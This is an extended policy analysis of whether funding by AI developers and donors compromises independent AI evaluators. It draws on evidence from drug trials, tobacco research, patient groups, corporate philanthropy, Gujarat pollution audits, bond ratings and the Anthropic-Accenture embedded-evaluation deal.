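Some campaigners share the donors' fear of catastrophe but think evaluations were the wrong thing to fund. They want governments to ban superintelligence, and they argue that a developer should have to prove that its work will not kill everyone. Evaluations leave the burden of proof on the public, because the developer can carry on until an outsider shows a particular model is dangerous. Evaluators cannot show that a model is safe, as the British institute openly says. The company gets free testing, and a report that a model can't yet cause a disaster may make politicians complacent.

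The campaigners also think that evaluations are useful only if a law stops companies from releasing dangerous models. They knew of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked or delayed. They think donors and staff chose evaluation partly because it causes less conflict than lobbying, and that this choice drew effort away from passing the laws that evaluations need. Campaign groups compete with evaluators for the same donations, so they have a reason to argue this strongly.

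The main reply is that evaluations did not put the burden of proof on the public, because products are generally legal until lawmakers decide otherwise. American drug makers have had to prove that new medicines are both safe and effective only since 1962, when Congress tightened the rules after a disaster. By then, Congress had an experienced agency to enforce them, and evaluators could give lawmakers similar experience to build on. The EU AI Office's powers and the Illinois audit law also weaken the complaint that no law uses evaluations, though neither requires developers to prove that a model is safe before release.

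Open Philanthropy's second request dealt with part of the objection. It asked for tests hard enough that a high score would be strong evidence of danger. These could support "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to take a specific step, such as pausing training, if a model reaches a certain level of ability. The developer would then have to act on a bad result, but these promises are mostly voluntary.

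Benchmarks can also help companies by giving them a target. In the forum post *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants*, defun (2024) pointed out that at least two grants from the first request went to professors who were developing AI agents. Princeton University, for example, received $1,045,620 for a test of software engineering. Such a test shows the public how fast agents are improving, but also shows developers where their agents fail.

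### Do evaluators share one outlook?

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton make a broader criticism in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They argue that AI safety is built on ideas from effective altruism and the study of human extinction, and that its community maintains these ideas through online forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. Philanthropists have paid for much of this activity. If many experts learned to think about AI in the same few places, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

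However, someone has to train the first specialists in any new subject, and those people will pass on their own view of it. The concern also extends beyond people whom these donors trained. Open Philanthropy's second request cites a paper on the risks of rapid AI progress co-written by Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who were famous for their work on neural networks long before AI safety grants were common. Myers's results also make it unlikely that grants converted many established scientists. The results are much weaker evidence about students, whose views the donors' programmes could have influenced more easily.

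Critics on the American right see the evaluators as a partisan network. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes a cycle in which safety groups publicise alarming incidents, donors subsidise journalists who report on them, and the resulting fear gives the same groups more power. Much of its evidence is personal and institutional connections. For example, it objects that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders and that METR works with RAND, which gets more than half of its money from the US government, but neither fact is relevant to whether METR measures AI agents correctly.

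The article's stronger objection is that investors in AI companies also support the bodies that assess them. This is true of Moskovitz and Tallinn, both early investors in Anthropic. Conservatives also have some reason to suspect a political slant in what Good Ventures funds, because it stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks.

Support for IVOs is nevertheless bipartisan, according to Kalkar and colleagues, who cite a poll in which 86% of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards, even if these slowed development. This doesn't show that evaluators choose their topics without political bias. If conservative donors funded their own evaluators, comparing those evaluators' tests with the tests run by existing ones would give a better idea of how much the choice of topic depends on who pays.

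## Does industry money change what researchers and watchdogs conclude?

Medicine has far more research to compare than AI evaluation does. Drug companies, governments and charities all pay for clinical trials, and the published reports usually name the funder. Since the mid-1990s, hundreds of studies have used those reports to check whether trials turn out better for a company when it pays for them.

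### Drug trials

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, has pooled many of these comparisons in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. The current version, from 2017, combines 75 papers on drugs and medical devices, which compared more than 8,000 trials according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion overall. If 50 in every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 sponsored ones would.

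Part of this has an innocent explanation. By the time a company pays for a large trial, it has usually dropped its weaker drugs, while a public funder may be testing an old treatment because nobody knows whether it works. But the quality of the drugs can't explain why conclusions agreed with results only 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies as in other studies. This figure comes from just six papers, so it is less certain than the others.

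Newer figures show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably higher than they would be for trials in general, because doctors tend to cite trials in which a new treatment succeeds.

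Academic authors do not necessarily control the work. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials that *The Lancet* published in 2008 and 2009. In only one did academic authors enter the data without the involvement of the sponsor or a contractor.

### How a sound trial can favour its sponsor

Cochrane's reviewers found little sign that companies run bad trials. Sponsored trials assigned patients to treatments at random and kept track of them afterwards about as well as other trials did. They were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. The standard checks for bias would therefore have missed the problem.

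Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) relays the reviewers' list of other ways a sponsor can affect the outcome, starting with how it frames the question. Suppose a company has a new painkiller and must decide what to test it against. The drug will probably beat a placebo. It might lose to the best existing painkiller at full strength but beat the same painkiller at a low dose. At a very high dose, the older drug would cause more side effects, so the new one would look safer. All four trials could be honest and well run, yet a doctor who read only one could be badly misled.

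A sponsor can also choose what to publish. If a company runs twenty trials of a drug that does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a benefit, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the company publishes only that trial, the literature will contain a methodologically sound study in favour of a useless drug. Cochrane found no difference in selective outcome reporting, but that check looks for results missing from published studies, so it cannot detect studies that were never published.

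An AI developer has similar choices. It can ask an evaluator to test a model's knowledge of biology but not its skill at manipulating people. It can compare the model with its own previous model or a rival's, and it decides which outside tests to mention in its system card.

A drug company wants to show that its product works, while an AI developer wants high scores for useful skills and low scores for dangerous ones. The closest medical parallel to a test for dangerous skills is a study of side effects, and there is little good evidence on how sponsorship affects those studies. Cochrane found only four papers that compared results on harms between sponsored studies and others. The estimates were so imprecise that sponsored studies might be anywhere from a third less likely to nearly three times as likely as others to report reassuring results.

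Careless testing also has different effects in AI and medicine. A sloppy drug trial will often miss a real benefit, which gives the sponsor a reason to pay for a good one. A sloppy AI safety test makes a dangerous model look safe, so the developer has less to lose from it. Checking the evaluator's methods would therefore be more useful in AI than it is in medicine.

### Passive smoking

Tobacco research is closer to AI evaluation in that both are about harm. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 reviews of research on passive smoking. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 31 of them, and 29 of those (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). The gap remained after Barnes and Bero allowed for the reviews' quality, topic and year,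 and whether they were peer reviewed.

The reviewers were all interpreting research on the same smoke, so a better product cannot explain this gap. The gap could still arise if companies hired scientists who already doubted the danger. Lawsuits later forced the tobacco companies to release internal documents, which show that they selected sympathetic researchers and also changed what at least one author wrote.

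*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes how the tobacco industry chose which research to fund. The industry's Council for Tobacco Research boasted in 1986 that it had spent more than $130 million on independent research, which had led to nearly 2,600 papers. Lawyers usually decided who got the money, and they rejected proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. They funded work on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. Most of the grants paid for research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Much of it was good science, and the companies' lawyers showed a jury the list of universities that had received grants.

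*Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* gives evidence of direct influence. Executives at Philip Morris commissioned consultants to write review articles for medical journals. One consultant first concluded that secondhand smoke was an independent risk factor for sudden infant death, but the executives persuaded the consultant to say that its role was "less well established". The consultant disclosed the company's funding but not the full extent of its involvement. By 2004, other medical papers had cited the review at least 19 times.

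Tobacco is an extreme case because the companies privately accepted that smoking caused cancer while publicly denying it, whereas AI developers openly discuss the dangers of their products. The tobacco evidence is therefore a poor guide to how often an AI company would try to change an evaluator's conclusion, but it does show that a funding disclosure can leave out what matters most. Readers of an evaluation would also want to know whether the company saw a draft and what changed afterwards.

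### Patient groups

Patient groups resemble AI oversight organisations more closely than drug researchers do. They are nonprofits that speak for the people a product affects, and governments consult them about which drugs to approve and pay for. *Industry funding of patient and health consumer organisations* (Fabbri, Parker and colleagues, 2020) combines 26 studies of patient groups' links with drug and device companies.

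Fifteen of the studies measured the share of groups that took industry money, which ranged from 20% to 83%. Only 27% of the funded groups disclosed this on their websites, although that figure comes from studies from 2008 to 2012. In submissions to government consultations, the disclosure rate was 0% in one study and 91% in another. The difference seems to come from the two agencies' rules, which suggests that a regulator can get this information fairly easily by requiring it.

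Four studies compared patient groups' funding with their positions on controversial issues, and the funded groups generally supported their sponsors' interests. This evidence is thin because every study in the review looked at a single point in time, so none could show whether a group changed its position after receiving the money. People with a serious illness often want quick access to new drugs, as do the manufacturers, so the two sides might have agreed without any payment. They don't always agree, though, and HIV groups opposed the manufacturers and helped bring down the price of the drugs.

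Patient organisations vary widely in how much they depend on industry money. *Patient organizations involvement in healthcare* describes a British study in which most groups did not depend financially on industry but a few relied on it heavily. According to *Commercial influences on patient and public involvement*, industry supplied 98% of the income of the International Alliance of Patients' Organizations in 2022. Fabbri's team planned to check whether the effects of funding differed with the share of income it provided, but there was too little data. So evaluators cannot learn from the field most like AI oversight how much company money is too much, which is one of the questions that matter most to them.

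Some companies also have a say in how the groups are run. In a reply to patient groups' comments on its review (2020), Fabbri's team repeated a finding that 36% of major American groups had industry executives on their governing boards. The team noted that most voluntary codes agreed between patient groups and industry do not explicitly forbid this.

Researchers in this area form a fairly small group. Bero worked on both the passive smoking study and Cochrane's review, and Barbara Mintzes worked on both Cochrane's review and Fabbri's. Agreement among the three papers is therefore slightly weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated teams would be, though the two later reviews rely mostly on other people's studies.

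### Corporate gifts and comments to regulators

American federal agencies usually have to publish a draft of a new rule, invite public comments and consider them before finalising it. Officials may trust a charity's comment more than a company's because the charity has nothing to sell. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, investigated what happens when the company has recently given the charity money.

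The study matched comments that organisations filed between 2003 and 2016 with tax records of gifts from the foundations of large companies. The sample included 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits that had commented on at least one rule.

One study measured how often a company and a nonprofit comment on the same rule. The chance that a particular pair did so in a given year was only 0.175%. It was 0.133 percentage points higher, an increase of 76%, if the company's foundation had given to the nonprofit in that year or the year before.

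A drug company might support a health charity, and both might comment on health rules, without the support and the comments affecting each other. Bertrand and colleagues therefore compared each pair's comments in years with and without a recent gift. Suppose a pair comments on the same rule in one year out of ten without a recent gift, and in two years out of ten with one. The pair's general interest in health is present in all twenty years, so it can't explain the difference. The 76% increase comes from comparing pairs in this way. A stricter version, which also allows for years in which the company or the nonprofit was unusually active, gives a 46% increase.

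They also looked at gifts made in the year after a comment. If a growing friendship explained both the gifts and the comments, these later gifts should also be associated with shared comments. In the strictest version of the analysis, they were not, which suggests that the timing of the money matters.

The researchers then compared the comments' wording, using a method related to the one Myers used on scientific papers, which gives more weight to unusual terms. After a recent gift, the nonprofit's comment was closer to the company's by 4.7% of a standard deviation, or by 6.1% when they compared each nonprofit-company pair with itself. Both differences are small, and the second is only marginally statistically significant.

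A nonprofit and its donor might use similar words to express opposite opinions, so Bertrand and colleagues also measured how negative each comment was. Recent gifts made no consistent difference to how closely the tone of a nonprofit's comment matched its donor's. They take this as evidence that the nonprofits were not using the same vocabulary to argue against their donors. The result also leaves open the possibility that gifts lead nonprofits to discuss a company's subjects more than to take its side.

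Finally, the researchers found that the agency's published explanation of the finished rule was closer to the company's comment, by 16% of a standard deviation, when a nonprofit with a recent gift from that company had also commented. In these cases, officials at agencies that often name commenters also mentioned the company 33% more often. The results did not change after accounting for the company's spending on lobbyists. But the researchers could not see every private conversation between companies and officials, so the link between the nonprofits' comments and the agency's attention is less certain than the link between gifts and comments.

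Two explanations fit these patterns. Nonprofits may sell their opinions, or a company may find a nonprofit that happens to agree with it on a new rule and pay for the staff time to say so. Comparing the same company and nonprofit over time rules out lasting agreement between them as the explanation, but it can't rule out a company that gives only when the nonprofit's views suddenly become useful. Bertrand and colleagues think such precise targeting would be difficult. If it does happen, the money changes what AI oversight calls the nonprofit's capacity and not its findings, but an official who doesn't know about the gift will still mistake a subsidised comment for a spontaneous one.

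Their case studies include some plain examples of influence. Save the Children had campaigned for taxes on sugary drinks in several American states and cities, but dropped the effort in 2010 after receiving more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo the year before. The Florida branch of the NAACP filed comments copied word for word from the lobbying materials of an electricity company that had given it $225,000. A coal company stopped its regular gifts to the NAACP's St. Louis branch, explaining that "We only give money to our friends", after the branch criticised coal to the environmental regulator.

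Most corporate charity is probably not politically motivated. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues estimated in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020) that 6.3% of it may be.

*Hall of Mirrors* applies best to AI campaign groups and think tanks, which testify and comment on laws much as the nonprofits it studied do. It is less informative about evaluators. Gifts seemed to have less effect on whether research and policy organisations commented, although that result is marginal at best. The study also omits personal gifts by company executives because the tax records do not show them, so it would have missed most gifts from developers' staff, like those to Transluce.

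### AI ethics at four universities

Technology companies have funded a good deal of the academic work on AI ethics. Abdalla and Abdalla searched the published CVs of computer science faculty at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for funding from fourteen companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

One study found 49 faculty members who had published at least one paper on AI ethics since 2015. Of the 33 whose funding it could establish, 19 (58%) had received grants or awards from the companies it examined. The share among all 49 could be from 39% to 71%, depending on how many of the other 16 had also received them. If past jobs and support during graduate study are included, 32 of the 33 had some financial link, but this definition is broad enough to include a student internship decades ago.

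Abdalla and Abdalla present industry funding as a way for companies to influence ethics research. But in their tables, the share of faculty with industry funding is 58% both among ethicists and among all faculty working on AI. The companies therefore seem to have been funding AI research in general rather than singling out ethicists.

Conferences also have ties to the same companies. Google sponsored FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, in all three years that Abdalla and Abdalla checked. Microsoft and Facebook each sponsored it in two. At NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, all but one of the workshops on ethics or fairness from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser with current or recent ties to a large technology company. The exception was a workshop on finance that featured the heads of AI at four big banks.

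None of this shows that the money changed anyone's conclusions, and Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim it did. They argue that funding can distort research without anyone intending it, and they chose the comparison with tobacco partly to provoke readers who saw no problem. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, since technology companies have probably done more good than harm and no lawsuit has exposed their funding decisions. They also point out that Google has used the same reasoning, questioning a watchdog's critical research because Oracle, which had an incentive to hurt Google, was funding the watchdog.

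### Social media research

Research on social media resembles AI evaluation more closely because the scientists need the companies' permission. Only Meta, for example, can let an outsider run an experiment across Facebook. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. It checked whether their authors had worked for, taken money from or collaborated with Meta, Google, Microsoft or X within the three to five years that the journals' disclosure rules cover.

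Bak-Coleman and colleagues found industry ties in 49% of the papers they examined, but readers could have identified them in only 20%. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties. About a third of the papers with academic editors went to an editor with a recent industry link, and no published paper mentioned it. Assuming that anonymous reviewers had ties as often as named ones, the researchers estimate that only one paper in five had no industry links among its authors, editors or reviewers.

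These figures are weaker evidence of influence than they seem. A paper counts as having ties if just one of its authors once wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee, even if the new paper is about Twitter. Only 21% of the authors had any ties, but a team of four picked at random from them would include at least one author with ties 61% of the time. On the other hand, many ties don't appear in public records. The researchers could find public sources for only 14% of the years of company funding listed on editors' CVs. They also disclose some ties of their own. Two of them belong to a university centre that has received money and computing credits from Microsoft.

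The study's most useful result is that industry ties varied by topic. If companies had no effect on what scientists study, about half of the papers on each topic should have ties. That was roughly true of mental health, political behaviour and social networks. But ties were unusually common in research on why people share false news, which puts the blame on users, and scarce in research on how the platforms themselves work, which could put it on the companies.

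The papers with industry ties also drew about twice as much attention as the others, including in policy documents. Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether this is because of better data, corporate publicity or the scientists' fame. Whatever the cause, research with company links is the most likely to reach legislators.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot separate selection from influence, and they did not compare the conclusions of papers on the same topic. Their study is therefore good evidence that agendas and money go together in a field that depends on companies for access, but it provides no evidence about findings. Evaluators may face stronger pressure than these scientists, because if Meta refuses an academic data, the academic can study something else and keep a university salary.

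### New America and Google

In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for favouring its own shopping service. Barry Lynn, who ran the Open Markets team at New America, a Washington think tank, published a statement praising the decision. New America had received more than $21 million since 1999 from Google, from Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, and from Schmidt's family foundation.

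That August, Kenneth Vogel reported in the New York Times that Schmidt had complained to New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter. A few days after the statement appeared, Slaughter told Lynn that the team of about ten people would have to leave. Slaughter wrote in an email that the decision was "in no way based on the content of your work" but accused Lynn of endangering the whole institution. New America denied that Google was behind the decision and blamed Lynn's failure to be open and cooperative with colleagues. Google said it had not threatened to withdraw its funding.

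The timing makes Lynn's account plausible, but both sides could be telling the truth as they saw it. The head of an institution that relies on a donor may sincerely see a colleague who surprises that donor as uncooperative. Outsiders cannot know whether Slaughter would have tolerated the same behaviour towards a company that gave New America nothing. Lynn's team continued to criticise Google as the separate Open Markets Institute, but without New America's name and resources.

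### The missing comparison in AI

Nobody seems to have published a study of AI research that compares the conclusions of industry-funded papers with those of other papers on the same question, as the studies Cochrane pooled for medicine did. Work on AI has counted industry ties and research topics. This is easier because a funding statement is either there or not, whereas someone has to read each paper to judge whether its conclusion suits the funder.

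AI research also offers fewer studies to compare than drug research. Many trials may test one class of drug, but few outsiders test a given AI model, which is often out of date within months. A fair comparison would need two evaluators with different funders to test the same version of a model for the same danger, with equal access, and to publish whatever they found. Government institutes and independent evaluators sometimes examine the same new model, so the material for a small study may already exist.

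## What happens when a company pays its own inspector?

Studies of commercial inspection can directly compare two inspectors who take a reading from the same chimney or rate the same bond. Nobody seems to have made such a comparison for AI research. In most commercial inspection markets, the company under inspection chooses and pays the inspector. Economists call this arrangement issuer-pays, after credit rating, in which a company that issues a bond (borrows money from investors) pays an agency to judge how likely it is to repay.

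### What an honest report can cost

Suppose that an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from one client, and that each year the client has a 90% chance of renewing the contract. The auditor can expect $180,000 next year, $162,000 the year after, and a little less every year after that. Ignoring interest, the expected total is:

$200,000 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = $200,000 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = $1.8 million

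Now suppose that the auditor finds a serious problem, and that reporting it would lower the yearly chance of renewal to 50% for good. The expected total becomes:

$200,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = $0.2 million

An honest report would cost the auditor $1.6 million, or eight years' profit from this client. The fee for this year's audit is the same whatever the auditor concludes, so a ban on payment by results would not change that loss. The client does not need to make threats, as long as the auditor can guess how it will react.

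If a regulator assigns the auditors instead, an unfavourable report doesn't reduce an auditor's chance of getting next year's work, even if the client still pays the fee. The conflict of interest comes from the client's power to choose the auditor. Assignment doesn't make auditors careful, though, because a lazy auditor earns as much as a thorough one, and it doesn't stop a client from offering a bribe.

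### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on this question comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator to test a different way of hiring auditors (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them, even though audit teams had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200–300. Plants that hired their own auditors paid about $480 on average, while a proper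 audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about $800, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, in 2009 and 2010. A lottery assigned 233 of them to a new system, while the other 240 hired their own auditors as before. Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges never audited this class of plant, so they had no clients among them. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the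 average at $900.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors had put 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one just under the limit, because it passes without looking suspiciously clean.

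Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was complying. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, but 39% of its particle readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings at the same plants.

Better auditors signing up for the new system can't explain the result, because in the second year 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm reported more pollution at plants it had been assigned than at plants that had hired it. Six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants had improved most. Plants had reason to worry about an honest report because the regulator had cut off electricity or water to about a tenth of them in the year before the study.

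The new system combined random assignment of auditors, central payment, re-measurement and accuracy pay, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can pocket a higher fee or take a bribe. If plants still choose their auditors, checks do less good, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. And a randomly assigned auditor can't do the job well if the fee doesn't cover the cost. Testing every workable combination would have taken twelve groups of about 40 plants each. The researchers did find some evidence that accuracy pay helped on its own, but it doesn't come from the randomised comparison between plants.

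The experiment is good evidence that the same inspectors behave differently under different incentives, and this probably carries over to AI. The remedy carries over less well. An engineering college can remeasure a chimney with the same equipment ten days later, but AI evaluators design many of their own tests and disagree about what the scores mean. Repeating a test would catch an evaluator who invented a score, but not one who chose an easy test. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms that could be assigned at random, and a regulator that punished plants.

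### Bond ratings before and after a change of payer

The American rating agency Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970. Its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974, then made the same switch. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used the gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

When only Moody's charged issuers, S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A change in the economy can't easily explain this, because it would have affected Moody's ratings as well. The rise was also limited to bonds whose issuers S&P had more reason to please, because the bonds probably brought in higher fees or the issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

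The effect was modest. Jiang and colleagues estimated that ratings rose by about 20% of a category on average, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category and the rest staying the same. The rise lowered issuers' interest rates by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved them an average of $51,000 a year in 1974, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

The study shows that S&P's ratings moved towards Moody's when S&P changed who paid it, but it doesn't show which ratings were right. S&P's earlier ratings might have been too harsh, and investors who pay for ratings can have their own preferences about the results. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises preliminary evidence that raters working for investors favour ratings that suit their clients' existing investments. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated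 investors.

Default rates give a better check on accuracy. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had higher ratings than otherwise similar companies, yet defaulted just as often. The advantage was larger for companies with more incentive to pressure the agency or to manipulate the information they gave it. Investors seem to have noticed, because they paid less for these companies' bonds than the ratings would suggest. The finding is a correlation, but the companies' quality doesn't easily explain it, and it suggests that repeat business can make an inspector more lenient over time.

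### Mortgage securities

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them. A bank that did not get the top rating, AAA, from one agency could try another, as Kalkar and colleagues recount in their paper on independent verification organisations. Many securities backed by risky loans got top ratings, then were downgraded when the housing market collapsed.

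Shopping around can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose each of four agencies has a 20% chance of mistakenly giving a weak security the top rating, and their mistakes are independent. A bank that asks all four and uses the best answer has about a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of getting the top rating.

Some of the inaccurate ratings were probably not honest mistakes. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang of collateralised debt obligations, which are complex bundles of loans and other debts. Within a single agency, the staff who monitored these securities judged them more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, and the size of the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Jiang and colleagues also cite work by He, Qian and Strahan, which found that large issuers of mortgage-backed securities received better ratings. This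 is weaker evidence, because large issuers might have had better loans.

Issuer-pays can't be the whole explanation, because it had been the normal arrangement for more than thirty years by then. Former Moody's employees told the official inquiry into the crisis that after the agency sold shares to the public, its culture changed and it pushed staff to focus on revenue and market share. If they were right, an inspector's owners can matter as much as its clients. This is relevant to Irregular and Apollo Research, whose investors expect them to grow.

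### Consultancy for audit clients

Enron, an American energy company, hid its losses until it collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from the company. According to Tech Policy Press, Andersen saw signs of fraud but ignored them to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

An auditor that also sells other services to its client loses more money by giving an honest adverse report. If the auditor in the invented example also sold the client consultancy worth $300,000 a year in profit, and the client would treat both contracts the same way, an adverse report would cost the auditor $4 million instead of $1.6 million. The client can also use consultancy as a reward more easily than the audit, because companies must have an audit but can buy advice from anyone.

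In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit and set up a nonprofit board to oversee auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, argued for requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea, and companies still choose and pay their auditors.

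### Reputation and liability

Defenders of issuer-pays argue that an inspector's reputation is worth more than any one client. Suppose the auditor in the example has 50 clients, each worth $1.8 million in expected future profit, and would lose all of them if anyone discovered a false report. Hiding one client's problem saves $1.6 million and puts $90 million at risk, so it makes financial sense only if the chance of discovery is below about 1.8%. An auditor with five clients has only $9 million to lose, so hiding the problem makes financial sense if the chance of discovery is below about 18%.

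There is some evidence that concern for their reputation restrains rating agencies. S&P raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, and by a fraction of a category. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, compared ways of paying for ratings and concluded that issuer-pays gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. Even among mortgage securities, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. But the default rates only show that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order. If 10% of top-rated and 40% of lower-rated securities defaulted, the order would be correct, but the top rating would still have badly misled anyone who thought it meant nearly no risk. *An Empirical Analysis of Changes in the Relative Timeliness*, which compares issuer-paid with investor-paid ratings, sets out the reputation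 argument but also notes that several studies have found that the payer affects the level of ratings.

Reputation also works slowly. Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, collapsed after the Enron scandal, but by then thousands of people had lost their jobs and pensions because of the fraud.

There is less evidence that legal penalties keep paid inspectors honest. Gujarat's regulator could strike off dishonest auditors, but auditors still filed false reports on a large scale, presumably because they didn't expect anyone to check. Liability could also discourage honesty if the inspected company is the one likely to sue. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that legal protection can make evaluators less likely to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions. A federal draft bill from June 2026 would protect American IVOs from all lawsuits except those over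 wilful misconduct, so it would also protect IVOs that were merely careless.

Most AI evaluators are more like an auditor with five clients than one with fifty, because few companies build the most advanced models. They still face some risk that a lenient evaluation will be discovered, since a government institute may test the same model.

### Which AI assessments do companies pay for?

Outsiders often can't tell which assessments a developer has paid for. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a set of company answers collected by a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, covers outside tests that companies had commissioned before releasing a model. OpenAI named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, which has since become Irregular. This list mixes public bodies and a nonprofit that refuses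 company money with businesses that sell their services. In another answer, a company acknowledged using outside organisations but declined to name them, so readers couldn't check for conflicts of interest.

OpenAI described its approach in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). According to a summary by the marketing blog Stan Ventures, OpenAI gives assessors money or subsidised computing, never links payment to the results, and reviews drafts only to remove proprietary or risky information. The payment rule is sensible, but the auditor in the invented example also had a fixed fee and still stood to lose $1.6 million. An assessor that hopes to test OpenAI's next model is in the same position.

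Developers also control how much time evaluators get. Kalkar and colleagues report that some developers have demanded extremely short turnaround times. In Gujarat, plants paid too little for auditors to take proper readings. Giving evaluators only a few days to examine a new model could have much the same effect, even if nobody lies.

### Anthropic and Accenture

The largest paid arrangement so far is between Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* that staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. They are to attack its models to find weaknesses, assess whether the models behave as intended, and test the safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build this capacity, and Reuters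 reported the total as $2 billion. Anthropic's half, spread evenly, would be $200 million a year, about two and a half times the British institute's budget.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the evaluator's work directly. The company's announcement said that the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that Anthropic would pay because neither yet exists. There are also no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or must report.

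Accenture was already Anthropic's business partner. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to help other firms adopt Claude, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use it. Accenture has since become the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It earns money by helping clients use the models its evaluators will be judging. An alarming report could put off those clients, which gives Accenture a reason, separate from its evaluation fee, to dislike bad news.

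This looks much like the conflict that Congress tried to limit after Enron. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes a professional auditing system, recommends limiting the other services that AI auditors can sell to the companies they audit, as accounting rules do. It also recommends public registers of conflicts of interest and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and those companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* advises evaluators to avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess, which Accenture would struggle to do.

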